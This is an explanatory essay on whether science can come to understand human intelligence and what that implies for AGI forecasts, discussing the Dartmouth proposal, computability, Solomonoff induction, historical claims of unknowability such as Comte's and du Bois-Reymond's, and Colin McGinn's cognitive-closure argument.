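# Can science understand human intelligence, and what does the answer imply for AI timelines?

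## The claim that science will come to understand human intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Bergmann and Downie (2024) report in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an IBM explainer, that researchers have no consensus on what would qualify. OpenAI's charter requires only that systems outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". An AI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will exist, usually given as a probability for each year.

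Many forecasters start from today's AI systems and how fast they improve, but an older line of thought starts from the human mind. It holds that because brains are part of nature and science keeps explaining nature, science will one day explain intelligence, and engineers will then build it. On this view, AGI is permanently out of reach only if some aspect of human intelligence is inaccessible in principle, meaning that science could never discover, model or understand it.

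The idea is as old as the field. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, sought support for ten people to spend two months at Dartmouth College. According to the Computer History Museum's *The 1956 Dartmouth Workshop and its Immediate Consequences*, the phrase "artificial intelligence" apparently first appeared in the proposal. The study would proceed on the conjecture that every aspect of learning, and any other feature of intelligence, can "in principle be so precisely described" that someone could make a machine simulate it.

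This was the first statement in AI of what can be called the accessibility premise, the claim that every aspect of human intelligence needed for building AGI is accessible in principle. The four proposers gave no argument for it, but they thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one problem in a single summer. Bergmann and Downie quote the sentence without the words "in principle". The omission is small, but it makes a claim about what is possible start to look like a claim about what is within reach.

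### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. The brain, a physical system, produces human intelligence.
2. Science will continue for as long as the work takes.
3. No aspect of human intelligence needed for building AGI is inaccessible in principle.
4. So science will eventually understand human intelligence.
5. Whatever science understands well enough, engineers can build.
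6. So AGI will eventually exist.

The least disputed part of the claim is that intelligence has a physical basis. The philosopher David Chalmers defends this in *The Singularity* (2010), a paper on the possibility of machines more intelligent than people. He argues that every organ of the body appears to be a machine, meaning a complex system of parts that interact according to laws, and he sees no sign that the brain is an exception. But a physical basis does not make intelligence accessible, since many physical facts are lost for good. The accessibility premise therefore needs its own support.

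The premise that science will continue matters more than it seems to. "Accessible" only means that someone could find the answer, but this will happen only if civilisation survives and people keep looking. Chalmers allows for this by adding "absent defeaters" to his conclusions. His defeaters are disasters, disinclination and active prevention, such as a nuclear war or a decision that the research is a bad idea.

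### Why the argument gives no date

If all the premises hold, the probability that AGI first exists before year t approaches 1 as t grows without limit. The argument establishes nothing else about timing, so it is consistent with a complete theory of intelligence arriving next spring or in the year 9000.

The claim that science will come to understand human intelligence does not imply a date, so any date has to come from another source. Chalmers includes "before long" in his first premise and stipulates that it means within centuries. In 2010 he gave a narrower personal estimate, putting the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at more than one half and saying he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He based this estimate on his judgement that the bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

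Someone can be certain that science will eventually produce AGI without having a view about when. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), the physicist David Deutsch argued that AGI must be possible, that the field had made no progress in six decades, and that a single idea might be all that was missing. The claim about progress is now out of date if large language models' abilities count as a step towards AGI. But the three claims were consistent, and Deutsch gave no date. John McCarthy, who had been one of the Dartmouth proposers, estimated the wait at 5 to 500 years.

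### From understanding to building

Understanding how something works does not imply being able to build it. Astrophysicists can explain in detail how a star shines, but nobody can build one. People often leave the step from understanding to building unstated because the word "understand" seems to include it.

There is some reason to think the gap is smaller for intelligence than for stars. McCarthy and colleagues granted that the computers of 1955 might have too little speed and memory to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but they thought the major obstacle was that nobody knew how to write the programs. If thinking is a kind of computation, then a precise enough description of it is practically a program, and we would only need a computer that could run it affordably. That could still be a serious obstacle, because a theory of intelligence might require more computing power than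 anyone can afford.

People also build things they do not understand. Brewers made beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* (2025), a page from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that attempts to understand intelligence stagnated for years, and that progress in AI came when developers learned to "grow" systems instead. So the six steps describe one way AGI could come about. Refuting the accessibility premise removes one reason to expect AGI, but gives no reason to rule it out.

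### What science would have to understand

In this argument, "intelligence" means the ability to learn, reason, plan and solve problems. Consciousness means having experiences, such as the taste of coffee. Bergmann and Downie separate the two by calling a machine with a conscious mind "strong AI", a term associated with the philosopher John Searle, and a machine with human-level abilities "AGI".

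Chalmers makes the same separation by stipulation, defining intelligence wholly by behaviour, meaning a system's physical outputs. Searle's best-known objection to AI, that a perfect imitation of a brain might still have no mind, therefore does not affect the forecast, since a system with those outputs would transform the world whether or not it felt anything. Consciousness would still matter to the forecast if it were nonphysical and steered behaviour in some way that no machine could reproduce, because a machine without it would then lack abilities as well as experiences. Chalmers has some sympathy for nonphysical views of consciousness but finds little evidence for this one, though he does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

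The argument also concerns minds in general, not any one person's. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* compares intelligence to fire. Chemists understand fire even though no two logs burn alike and perhaps nobody will ever be able to predict which splinter of a log will become the first ember to drift west. Similarly, a builder of AGI needs to understand the architecture of intelligence, the general mechanisms by which a mind learns, reasons and plans, but doesn't need to explain why a particular woman is afraid of geese.

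### Four meanings of "inaccessible"

People who call intelligence inaccessible may mean quite different things, and evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others.

They may mean that no compact account exists. Anyone can read last week's winning lottery numbers, for example, but no rule shorter than the numbers themselves generates them. For minds, this is a worry about the intelligibility of intelligence, which is how far efficient general intelligence follows from a few simple principles rather than many special-purpose tricks. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement argues for simple principles. It points out that a bee's brain is specialised for hives and cannot turn to building dams, whereas roughly the same human genes produced brains that chipped handaxes and brains that designed nuclear reactors. Some general pattern must be at work, it argues,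 or people would have needed a new brain area for each invention. This is good evidence that the brain contains general-purpose machinery, but weaker evidence that the machinery is simple, because a learner made of a thousand interlocking tricks could also get from handaxes to reactors. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves allow that a large language model may have no description that is both complete and short.

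Or they may mean that nobody can measure the facts. For example, nobody can now find out what tune a certain baker whistled on his way to work one morning in 1911. The question has a true answer that a child could understand, but no trace of it remains. The brain would pose the same problem if some detail that mattered to how it works vanished whenever anyone tried to record it.

A third possibility is that the account exists and the evidence is available, but people cannot understand the account. A dog could ride the same train every day and never learn to read the timetable, because it cannot form the concept of an hour or a number. Philosophers call this limitation cognitive closure, and Colin McGinn has argued that humans have it with respect to consciousness.

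Finally, the account may be impossible to model or compute. Meteorologists know the equations that govern moving air, but they cannot predict whether it will rain on a particular day next year, because tiny errors in measuring today's air grow until they make the forecast useless. Systems like this are called chaotic, and brains very plausibly contain chaotic processes. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) point out in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report on simulating brains, that as few as three neurons can behave chaotically. But brains keep working despite being noisy, so a simulated brain would only have to behave as the original might have behaved. The fact that chaos prevents exact predictions of what a person will say next year therefore does not imply that a mind is impossible to build.

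The other case is a computer program that appears frozen at 99 per cent and may be either stuck or only slow. An expert can tell which for many programs, but no computer program can give the right answer for every possible program. Better measurements would not remove this limit, because it comes from logic.

The Dartmouth conjecture is narrower than it first looks when compared with these four meanings. McCarthy and colleagues asked for a precise description, which could run to millions of pages, contain no simple principle, and be more than any single reader could take in.

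### What "computable" means

Something is computable if a digital computer could work it out by a step-by-step procedure, such as long multiplication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997, revised 2023) lists the logicians' conditions for such a procedure: it has a finite number of exact instructions, it reaches its result in a finite number of steps, a person could carry it out with pencil and paper, and it requires no insight or ingenuity.

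In the mid-1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proposed exact definitions to replace this informal idea. Turing's used an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. One version, the universal machine, can run the program of any other Turing machine and is essentially a model of the modern computer. According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can work out anything a person can work out by a rote procedure. Church's definition looked nothing like Turing's, but both describe exactly the same set of functions, which most logicians take as strong evidence for the thesis.

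Some things are not computable. Programs can be put in a numbered list, but the real numbers are too numerous for any list, so some real numbers have digits that no program can print. Nor can any program tell, for every program, whether it has frozen or will eventually finish, which is known as the halting problem. Other problems are computable but impractical. Checking a logical formula by listing every combination of true and false for its n component statements takes 2ⁿ rows, which is more than a billion billion for sixty statements.

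The Church-Turing thesis does not prove that a computer could simulate a brain, though writers on the mind often cite it as proof. Even Searle, a critic of AI, did so in 1992, and held that the conclusion followed trivially. Church and Turing were analysing what a human clerk can calculate with a pencil. The claim that a computer can simulate every finite physical system, to any desired accuracy, is a separate one about the laws of physics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes it as an open question. In 1981, for instance, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that an ordinary wave equation can lead from computable starting conditions to behaviour that no Turing machine can reproduce, though nobody knows whether those starting conditions can occur in nature.

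Deutsch's "must be possible" and Sandberg and Bostrom's case for simulating brains both rest on this physical claim, so Deutsch's conclusion is less secure than "must" suggests. However, the proposed exceptions are imaginary machines, artificial models or special conditions that nobody has observed, and none of them is brain tissue. Chalmers adds that if the brain did use an uncomputable physical process, engineers might build a device that uses the same process. The result would still be an artificial intelligence, though an ordinary computer could not run it.

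### Three routes to AGI

How much of the accessibility premise AGI needs depends on how people go about building it.

The understanding route is the one in the six steps: find out how human intelligence works, then build on that theory.

The copying route, also called whole brain emulation, is to scan a brain and simulate in detail what the scan recorded. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into neural dynamics (the brain's activity), connectomics (its wiring) and computational neuroscience. Bergmann and Downie write that emulation requires a greater understanding of the brain than anyone now has. This is right about the brain's parts, but misleading if it suggests that scientists must also understand how the parts together produce intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that a copier needs a database of low-level facts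 about the brain and the local rules by which its state changes from moment to moment, but not an explanation of why a piece of cortex is organised as it is. They think it entirely possible that scientists could learn every component and interaction and still have no insight into how these produce intelligence.

On the training route, developers optimise a large learning system on data and tasks without a theory of intelligence. They built today's large language models this way. Chalmers indirectly supports this route when he argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence without understanding or forethought, so people, who have both, should be able to produce it too. A critic can answer that evolution needed extraordinary luck, or a history too long and complex for anyone to repeat, but intelligence has still arisen at least once without a designer who understood it.

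The table sets the four meanings against the three routes.

| If, for human intelligence, ... | Understanding route | Copying route | Training route |
|---|---|---|---|
| no compact account exists | blocked, if the design has to start from simple principles | open | open |
| nobody can measure the facts | blocked, if the theory depends on those facts | blocked, if the copy depends on them | open |
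| people cannot grasp the account | blocked | open | open |
| nobody can model or compute it | blocked on a digital computer | blocked on a digital computer | blocked only if no computable method performs as well |

Only the understanding route requires the full accessibility premise. Copying the brain requires that people can measure and simulate it. Training requires even less, since the system may reach human-level performance by methods unlike the brain's. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that intelligence is understandable in principle, but write that their warning about superhuman AI does not depend on this, because developers could build such a system without anyone ever understanding how it thinks.

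## The argument from the past success of science

Nobody has yet produced a theory of intelligence, which would show that one is possible, so people who accept the accessibility premise usually defend it by pointing to science's success in other fields. They argue that many things that once looked permanently mysterious now have ordinary explanations, and that intelligence probably will too. Yudkowsky and Soares make a fuller case in the online supplement to their 2025 book, giving four reasons to think intelligence can be understood: claims that something is unknowable have a very poor record, intelligence shows regularities, research should be able to fill an obvious gap between neurons and everyday psychology, and researchers have already made some progress.

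The first of these is about the history of science, and the others are evidence about intelligence itself. The others matter because science's past success would be weak evidence that it can explain intelligence if intelligence were nothing like the things it has already explained.

### Evidence from intelligence itself

Yudkowsky and Soares think that even thousands of years ago, there was evidence that people could come to understand fire. It burned in many places and in much the same way each time, which suggested a common cause. The cause turned out to be matter rearranging itself into more tightly bound forms and releasing the difference in energy as heat. They see similar evidence for intelligence, which appears in every human and which evolution produced by blind search. Their example of the handaxes and the nuclear reactors also suggests that people could come to understand intelligence.

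Scientists know a lot about single neurons, and anyone can say that Bob went shopping alone because he was angry with Alice, but nobody can currently describe the steps by which Bob's neurons turn anger into a trip to the shop. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an account of those steps to a mechanic's knowledge of a car's differential, the gears that let the driven wheels turn at different speeds. A mechanic can't predict when a worn tooth will slip, but can predict precisely how the gears turn while they mesh.

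Their evidence that brains have such a level is that a person's mother can predict that person better than the best formal models of the brain can. They also point to people with amnesia who repeat the same joke word for word. The process that selects the joke must be stable enough to withstand small differences between one occasion and the next. Yudkowsky and Soares think researchers could in principle trace this process, including the neurons behind the wish to seem clever and the painting of a sailboat that prompts a joke about sailboats.

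The joke is good evidence that brains are not mostly noise. It is weaker evidence that brains can be described at a level a person could follow, because a calculation can give the same answer every time and still involve millions of neurons, none of which represents anything as simple as a wish to seem clever. The example of the mother has the same weakness. She predicts using her own brain, and she could not write down her method, just as she could not explain how she recognises a face.

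### Progress so far

Yudkowsky and Soares say their main reason for confidence is the progress already made. Their leading example is the rule to prefer simpler hypotheses, other things being equal. "My neighbour is a witch; she did it" sounds simpler than Maxwell's equations of electricity and magnetism, so "simple" needs a definition. They write that computer science, probability theory and information theory have solved questions like this, and they name the Solomonoff prior as one of the answers.

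In 1964, Ray Solomonoff published the idea of treating each hypothesis as a computer program that makes predictions. Shorter programs start with more weight, and in the usual version each extra binary digit halves it. Programs that predict badly lose weight as observations come in, and the forecast is the weighted average of all the programs. The witch hypothesis does badly because it predicts no particular observation. A program that reproduced the readings on a voltmeter would have to spell out everything the sentence about the witch leaves vague, and the extra length would reduce its starting weight.

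*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents the scheme as an excellent predictor that also fits ordinary intuitions about induction. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, sets out the mathematics behind this praise. Suppose a forecaster's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so that confident mistakes incur a large penalty. If the average initially gives a rival forecaster the weight w, its total penalty can never exceed the rival's by more than −log w, on any sequence of any length. With logarithms to base 2, a rival that starts with a weight of 1/1,024 can never get more than 10 points ahead.

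No computer can run this average over all computable forecasters. Sterkenburg traces this to a 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any program that predicts the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s, we can write a second program that runs the predictor and prints the opposite of its guess. The second program follows a definite rule, but the predictor gets every digit wrong. So no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Solomonoff's later followers weakened the requirement to a program that gets ever closer to the right value but may never finish. Sterkenburg concludes that this attempt fails too.

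Researchers have a precise and useful definition of "simple" and know what an ideal predictor would do, but they can't build one, so "solved" is too strong a word.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proved a related result that seems to count against simple principles. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg defines the complexity of a sequence as the length of the shortest program that generates it, and shows that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must be roughly that complex itself, even with unlimited time, memory and data. The theorem doesn't rule out a simple but powerful mind, because it only covers predictors that can learn every such sequence, including those in which each term is the opposite of the predictor's guess. Human brains never had to do that. Legg also shows that a very simple predictor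 can learn some sequences far more complex than itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a clearer example of success in Deep Blue, IBM's chess program. Programmers wrote it by hand and can explain what each part does, and it played at a superhuman level. This shows that people can fully understand a machine that beats them at something difficult. But Deep Blue could only play chess, so it provides little evidence about general intelligence.

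### Comte and the stars

Yudkowsky and Soares use the night sky as an example of something that once seemed beyond explanation. The best-known claim of that kind came from the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that astronomers might learn the shapes, distances, sizes and movements of the stars but would never have a way to study their chemical composition. He thought their average temperatures would stay hidden too. He argued, in a passage quoted in AIP's *Comte's Bad Prediction*, that any investigation of the stars has to come down to simple visual observation.

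Comte underestimated what could be observed. *Auguste Comte's Blunder* (Hearnshaw, 2010) recounts that Joseph Fraunhofer had already studied the dark lines that appear when a prism spreads out sunlight, and had found that the lines of Sirius and Betelgeuse differ. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff matched a pair of lines in sunlight with the bright lines that sodium produces in the laboratory, and deduced that the Sun contains sodium. By 1864 William Huggins and William Miller had described the spectra of about fifty stars. They reported nine elements in the star Aldebaran, though four were evidently mistakes.

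Measuring how much of each element a star contains took much longer. Astronomers first needed atomic theory, a theory of ionised gases and better laboratory measurements, and Hearnshaw estimates that the work took a century, counting from Comte. When Cecilia Payne found in her 1925 thesis that stars are mostly hydrogen and helium, she doubted her own result.

Comte claimed that nobody could ever measure certain facts, and he mistook the limits of the methods he knew for the limits of astronomy. Someone who says that no instrument could ever record what matters in a living brain risks making the same mistake. Comte's error is weaker evidence against the claim that people couldn't understand an explanation of intelligence even if they had one, since anyone can understand that the Sun contains sodium. It also gives no basis for predicting when science will explain intelligence. Kirchhoff refuted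 Comte about the Sun within 24 years, but nobody in 1835 had grounds for predicting 24 years rather than 240.

### Vitalism and Lord Kelvin

Vitalism, the belief that chemistry and physics could never fully account for living things, is a closer precedent than the stars because it concerned what organisms do. In *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares retell the textbook story in which Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a component of urine, by ordinary chemistry in 1828. They add in a note that some historians think the synthesis played a fairly small part in vitalism's decline.

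The argument's main example is the physicist Lord Kelvin, who wrote that life's influence on matter was "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". This is a poor example of a failed prediction, because "hitherto" means that Kelvin was describing science up to his own day, when nobody could explain how an acorn becomes an oak.

Kelvin went further in 1903, when he told a meeting at University College, London, that modern biologists were returning to belief in a vital principle. The Auckland Star's *Life and Natural Law* (1903) reported that several leading scientists objected in letters to *The Times*. The botanist William Thiselton-Dyer accused him of wiping out what Darwin had won, and the statistician Karl Pearson told him to argue about biology on biological grounds. The physiologist John Burdon Sanderson said that Hermann von Helmholtz had already put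 an end to the idea that life has special laws of its own. The episode is weaker evidence that experts in general are bad at judging what science can explain, because Kelvin was a great physicist who misjudged somebody else's field, and people in that field said so within weeks.

Vitalism did fail, however. Biologists found separate mechanisms for heredity, digestion, muscle contraction and much else, rather than a single secret of life, and together these mechanisms made a vital principle unnecessary. Life turned out to be understandable even though it wasn't simple, and the same could be true of intelligence.

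### Du Bois-Reymond's "ignorabimus"

One famous claim of unknowability has survived. In *Ignoramus et ignorabimus* ("we do not know and we will not know"), an 1872 speech to a society of German scientists and physicians, the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond imagined knowing the position and motion of every atom in a brain. He argued that this knowledge would still give no clue why those motions should come with pain or the smell of a rose.

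Du Bois-Reymond was not a vitalist. He expected that perfect knowledge of a muscle, a gland or a brain in dreamless sleep would explain it completely. He even imagined watching the brain do a sum "after the manner of a calculating-machine". In another passage he imagined someone taking the copying route, by assembling a duplicate of Julius Caesar atom by atom. The duplicate would have Caesar's memories, ambitions and abilities, but its maker would still not understand how atoms give rise to a mind.

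The speech is less clear about intelligence. In places du Bois-Reymond says that all higher mental operations will remain unintelligible, and he denies that brain science could explain even memory. In *Reconsidering the ignorabimus*, Pecere (2020) argues that du Bois-Reymond's real obstacle was sensation, meaning anything a person feels or experiences. Pecere reports that du Bois-Reymond believed evolved brain mechanisms could explain every other kind of mental content, including rational thought.

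Nobody has refuted the part about sensation. Philosophers now discuss much the same puzzle under the name "the hard problem of consciousness", which Chalmers introduced. So the most durable claim that something about the mind is unknowable concerns consciousness, and on Pecere's reading, the man who made it thought that science could understand reasoning.

### Limits that science has proved

In September 1930 the mathematician David Hilbert addressed the same society that had heard du Bois-Reymond 58 years earlier. He maintained that every mathematical problem is solvable, as Smith explains in *David Hilbert's Radio Address*. Hilbert also cited Comte. *Hilbert's Challenge* quotes Hilbert as saying that Comte could not find an unsolvable problem because "there is no such thing as an unsolvable problem".

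Within six years Alan Turing's work had supplied an unsolvable problem, the halting problem. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program will eventually stop. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs forever if the checker predicts it will stop and stops if the checker predicts it will run forever. The checker is wrong about that program, so no perfect checker can exist. Putnam later used the same trick against universal predictors. Hilbert could have replied, correctly, that a proof of impossibility also settles a question, but the checker would still be impossible to build.

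Weather forecasting has a different sort of limit. Errors in measuring the smallest swirls of air grow fastest, so each improvement in the instruments extends forecasts by less than the last. Meteorologists commonly put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks. This estimate comes from models and could change, unlike the halting result, which is a theorem.

These examples refute the idea that science can eventually achieve whatever people want. They are weaker evidence against the claim that science can understand intelligence, because researchers discovered both limits by understanding programs and moving air very well.

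A bigger problem for the induction is that it relies on decided cases, which are a biased sample. A single discovery can refute a claim that something is unknowable, but outside mathematics hardly anything can confirm one. Du Bois-Reymond's claim about consciousness, for example, is still undecided after more than 150 years. Nearly all the decided claims will therefore be false, even if many of the undecided ones are true.

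Solved mysteries are also easier to remember. Textbooks explain what stars are made of, but they have no chapter on the contents of Sophocles's lost plays, most of which are probably gone for good. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that memory can also make science's record look worse than it is, because people who grew up with biochemistry can't feel how baffling life once seemed and so underrate science's "winning streak". They are probably right, but that doesn't answer the objection that nobody has counted the failures. A fair test would list everything that the scientists of some past year called unanswerable and check how much of it their successors answered, instead of relying on a few famous cases in which scientists were proved wrong.

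### Where intelligence belongs

Since the overall success rate is unknown, the argument depends on which past cases intelligence resembles. The best match is life as biologists saw it around 1900, because intelligence is something organisms do, researchers can observe it and interfere with it, and it varies across species. Consciousness is hard to explain because a full account of the brain's workings seems to leave out experience. Intelligence doesn't raise this difficulty, since an account of how a brain solves a problem leaves out nothing comparable.

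The halting problem is a poor analogy for explaining human intelligence. Solving it would require one method that works on every possible program, while a theory of human intelligence has to explain one family of systems that already exist and mostly work.

The resemblance to life makes it likely that people can learn a great deal more about intelligence, but one essential piece could still stay out of reach. Yudkowsky and Soares try to close this gap in the argument by asking readers to imagine the claim that scientists a million years from now will know little more about intelligence than people knew in 2025. That claim would be foolish, but a sceptic can reject it and expect enormous progress while still doubting that the progress will be complete.

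The details of a particular mind are best compared to weather. Meteorologists can explain how thunderstorms form but can't predict where lightning will strike next June, and a science of intelligence might likewise explain how people make plans without predicting anyone's plans. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, since their comparison with fire allows that nobody may ever predict the embers. So the past success of science is evidence that we can learn the general principles of intelligence, but almost no evidence that we can learn every detail.

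General principles may not be enough for someone who hopes to build AGI from a theory. Solomonoff's scheme is about as general as a principle of learning can be, but nobody can run it. A builder needs an account of how brains get good results with limited time and energy, and much of that could lie in details that general principles leave out.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the question matters mainly for what people should do after halting the race to build superhuman AI, because their warning about such AI does not depend on the answer. If intelligence is understandable, people could in principle develop a mature science of it and use that science to work out how to make a superintelligence safe.

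## Colin McGinn's argument that some problems are closed to the human mind

The past success of science is weaker evidence against cognitive closure, where a true explanation exists but humans cannot form the concepts it depends on. The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that the link between the brain and consciousness is closed to us in this way. His argument was about consciousness, but if it also applied to intelligence, people would never understand how intelligence works.

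### What cognitive closure means

McGinn calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys, for example, presumably cannot grasp the property of being an electron. Electrons still exist and are not magical, so this closure comes from the limits of monkeys' minds.

In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) find three conditions in the idea of cognitive closure. First, the obstacle must lie in the thinker. Our inability to observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe doesn't count, because a cleverer creature living on Earth couldn't do it either. Second, the obstacle must hold in principle, not just for lack of time or money. Third, it must be complete, so that no true theory is possible at all.

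Two other thinkers made similar claims about human limits in general. In *The Modularity of Mind*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) used "epistemic boundedness" for the idea that built-in constraints limit which problems humans can solve, and therefore what they can know. He reasoned that any finite thinking system has a structure that limits what it can represent, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". The same would be true of a computer.

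The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people could solve but have not yet, from mysteries, which they could never solve. He argues that the same features of the mind that let children learn human languages make other possible languages unlearnable, and he suspects a similar trade-off in the abilities people use in science.

Fodor and Chomsky are probably right that some truths are beyond us, but those could all be truths that nobody will ever need. McGinn makes a stronger claim, because he names a particular question that people care about and says they will never answer it.

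### The argument about consciousness

McGinn begins by ruling out miracles. Brains cause experiences, so some natural property of the brain must explain how they do so, just as some natural property of matter explains how life arose from it. He calls this unknown property P and thinks there are only two places to look for it, consciousness itself and the brain.

People study their own consciousness by introspection, attending to what they feel or think. A man with toothache knows that it hurts, but he cannot find out how the pain depends on his nerves by attending to it, however carefully. McGinn adds that people can only form concepts of the kinds of experience they have themselves. A complete theory of how brains produce experience would explain what echolocation is like for a bat, and he thinks nobody could understand that part of it. So even if people could solve the problem for human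 brains, they could not solve it in general.

McGinn thinks that looking at the brain doesn't help either. He asks readers to imagine seeing something in a brain that would make it obvious why the brain is conscious, and predicts that they will fail. He thinks this is because the senses show us things arranged in space, and no arrangement of things in space seems able to explain an experience.

Scientists often infer the existence of things they can't see, so McGinn also has to show that they couldn't infer P. He suggests that people form new scientific concepts by stretching old ones. They arrived at the concept of a molecule, for example, by imagining much smaller versions of ordinary objects. Stretching a concept of something in space only produces another concept of something in space. He argues that a freer kind of inference would fail too, because physical causes are enough to explain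 physical observations of the brain, and scientists would therefore never have a reason to introduce P.

The step about looking at the brain is weak because it relies on our inability to imagine an explanation. Someone in 1750 would also have failed to imagine a visible feature of an acorn that explains how it becomes an oak.

The step about inference has a gap, because McGinn considers only what scientists could infer from observing the brain. Researchers can also ask people what they are experiencing, compare the answers with brain scans, and look for whatever explains the correlations. McGinn accepts that these correlations exist and need explaining, but he does not show that studying experience and the brain together could never produce the missing concept.

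### Dogs, rats and prime numbers

McGinn's more general argument compares humans with animals. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, writing in The Conversation (2019), summarises it as the idea that dogs and cats will never understand prime numbers, so human brains must be closed to something too. Edge's *Mysterianism*, a short essay on this school of thought, calls the comparison the school's simplest and best argument.

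In a later essay, *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, McGinn argues that such limits exist because mental abilities use energy, so evolution produces only those that help an animal survive. He grants that these abilities can also produce useless knowledge as a by-product, a large exception that includes most of astronomy and number theory. His explanation also fits badly with his 1989 claim that even a much larger brain would not solve the problem of consciousness. If a limit exists only because a better brain would use too much energy, a being with enough energy to run a better brain might not have that limit.

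The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that a dog can't even understand the question of whether there is a largest prime number, whereas people can ask questions, discuss them and improve them. Dennett also argued in 1996 that if people can in principle understand every English sentence, they should be able to understand the sentences that best explain consciousness. He wrote that an imaginary library of all possible books must include the best explanation that fits into 500 pages of short English sentences. But a reader can understand every sentence in a book without understanding the book, just as someone can check each line of a proof without seeing why it works. And if English can't express a concept needed to explain consciousness, even the best book in English will leave that concept out.

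The philosopher Uriah Kriegel made a related objection in 2003, which Bevandić (2017) explains in *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument*. Kriegel points out that rats don't understand trigonometry and aren't puzzled by it either. A person can understand the question "What does John weigh?" without knowing John's weight, but must know that "150 pounds" would be an answer and "yes" would not. Kriegel concludes that someone who cannot conceive of what would solve a problem has not fully understood it. If so, McGinn cannot claim both that people understand the question about consciousness and that the answer is beyond them.

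People can ask a question before they have the concepts that its answer requires. The ancient Greeks noticed that rubbed amber attracts straw, and they could ask why. They knew that an answer would have to name a cause, but they had no concept of an electron. Kriegel could reply that the Greeks were capable of acquiring the concept, as later people did. The disagreement is then about whether anyone who can ask a question must also be able to learn the answer. The example of John's weight does not settle this, because everyone who asks about it already knows what a pound is.

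As an alternative, McGinn suggests in *Interrogative Closure* that people may be "semi-closed" to some questions, able to ask them only in a confused form, as children sometimes do. That would explain why a question seems clear enough to worry about but people make no progress on it. He admits that examples are hard to find, because recognising one would require understanding the proper version of the question.

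The fullest defence of the comparison with animals is Erhan Demircioglu's 2016 paper in *Minds and Machines*, *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*. Demircioglu accepts that some animal limits may come from an inability to understand questions, but says others have nothing to do with language. A dog can't see the difference between red and green, for instance, and learning to ask about colours wouldn't change that. If animals have limits of this second kind, people could have them too, even though they have language. Demircioglu notes that people who believe they could never know what it is like to be a bat still think they understand the question.

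This is a good answer to Dennett and Kriegel, but Demircioglu makes only a modest claim for it. He compares the argument to Thomas Reid's case for life on other planets, which rested on their similarities to the Earth, such as having moons. An argument like that can show that an idea deserves to be taken seriously, but not that McGinn has found a property nobody will ever grasp.

### A true theory that nobody finds intuitive

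Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, argue that McGinn and Chomsky fail to distinguish two ways a subject might be beyond us. People might never find the true theory, or they might find it and never grasp it intuitively. Mathematicians can work out how many corners a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, has, though perhaps nobody can picture one. Quantum mechanics makes extremely accurate predictions, yet the physicist Richard Feynman said that nobody understands it. A true theory of consciousness could be just as baffling.

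Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of confusing the two. They say he concludes that the true theory is out of reach, but his evidence is that "the head spins" when people think about the problem. The criticism is fairer to McGinn's 1993 book *Problems in Philosophy*, where he used that phrase, than to the 1989 paper. In the paper he imagines God giving us P and thinks we would then stop being puzzled. He claims there that we can't get the concept, not that we would find it strange if we had it. But the criticism does apply to his step about looking at the brain, where his evidence is that nothing we can imagine seeing would remove the sense of mystery.

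Boudry and colleagues also object that McGinn judges the human mind by what a single brain can do without help. People cannot see X-rays, but they can photograph them. Writing gives them far more memory, and computers let them model the climate, which nobody could hold in mind. Collaboration matters even more. Physicists collectively understand the discovery of the Higgs boson, though probably no single physicist understands every detail of it.

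Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens see that human brains evolved to deal with medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity, and report that humans will never understand curved space-time. Humans have since come to understand it, although their biology has changed little.

The story is good evidence against the view that people can't understand things that were useless to their ancestors. It is much weaker evidence that tools can overcome every limit, because it only includes things that people did go on to learn. Boudry and colleagues don't claim that tools can overcome every limit. They expect research to get slower and more expensive, but see no reason to expect a point where it can go no further. They also want anyone who calls a problem permanently insoluble to show that no possible combination of tools would help. Nobody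 could show this, since nobody knows what people will invent, but the demand is fair when someone claims that a problem will never be solved.

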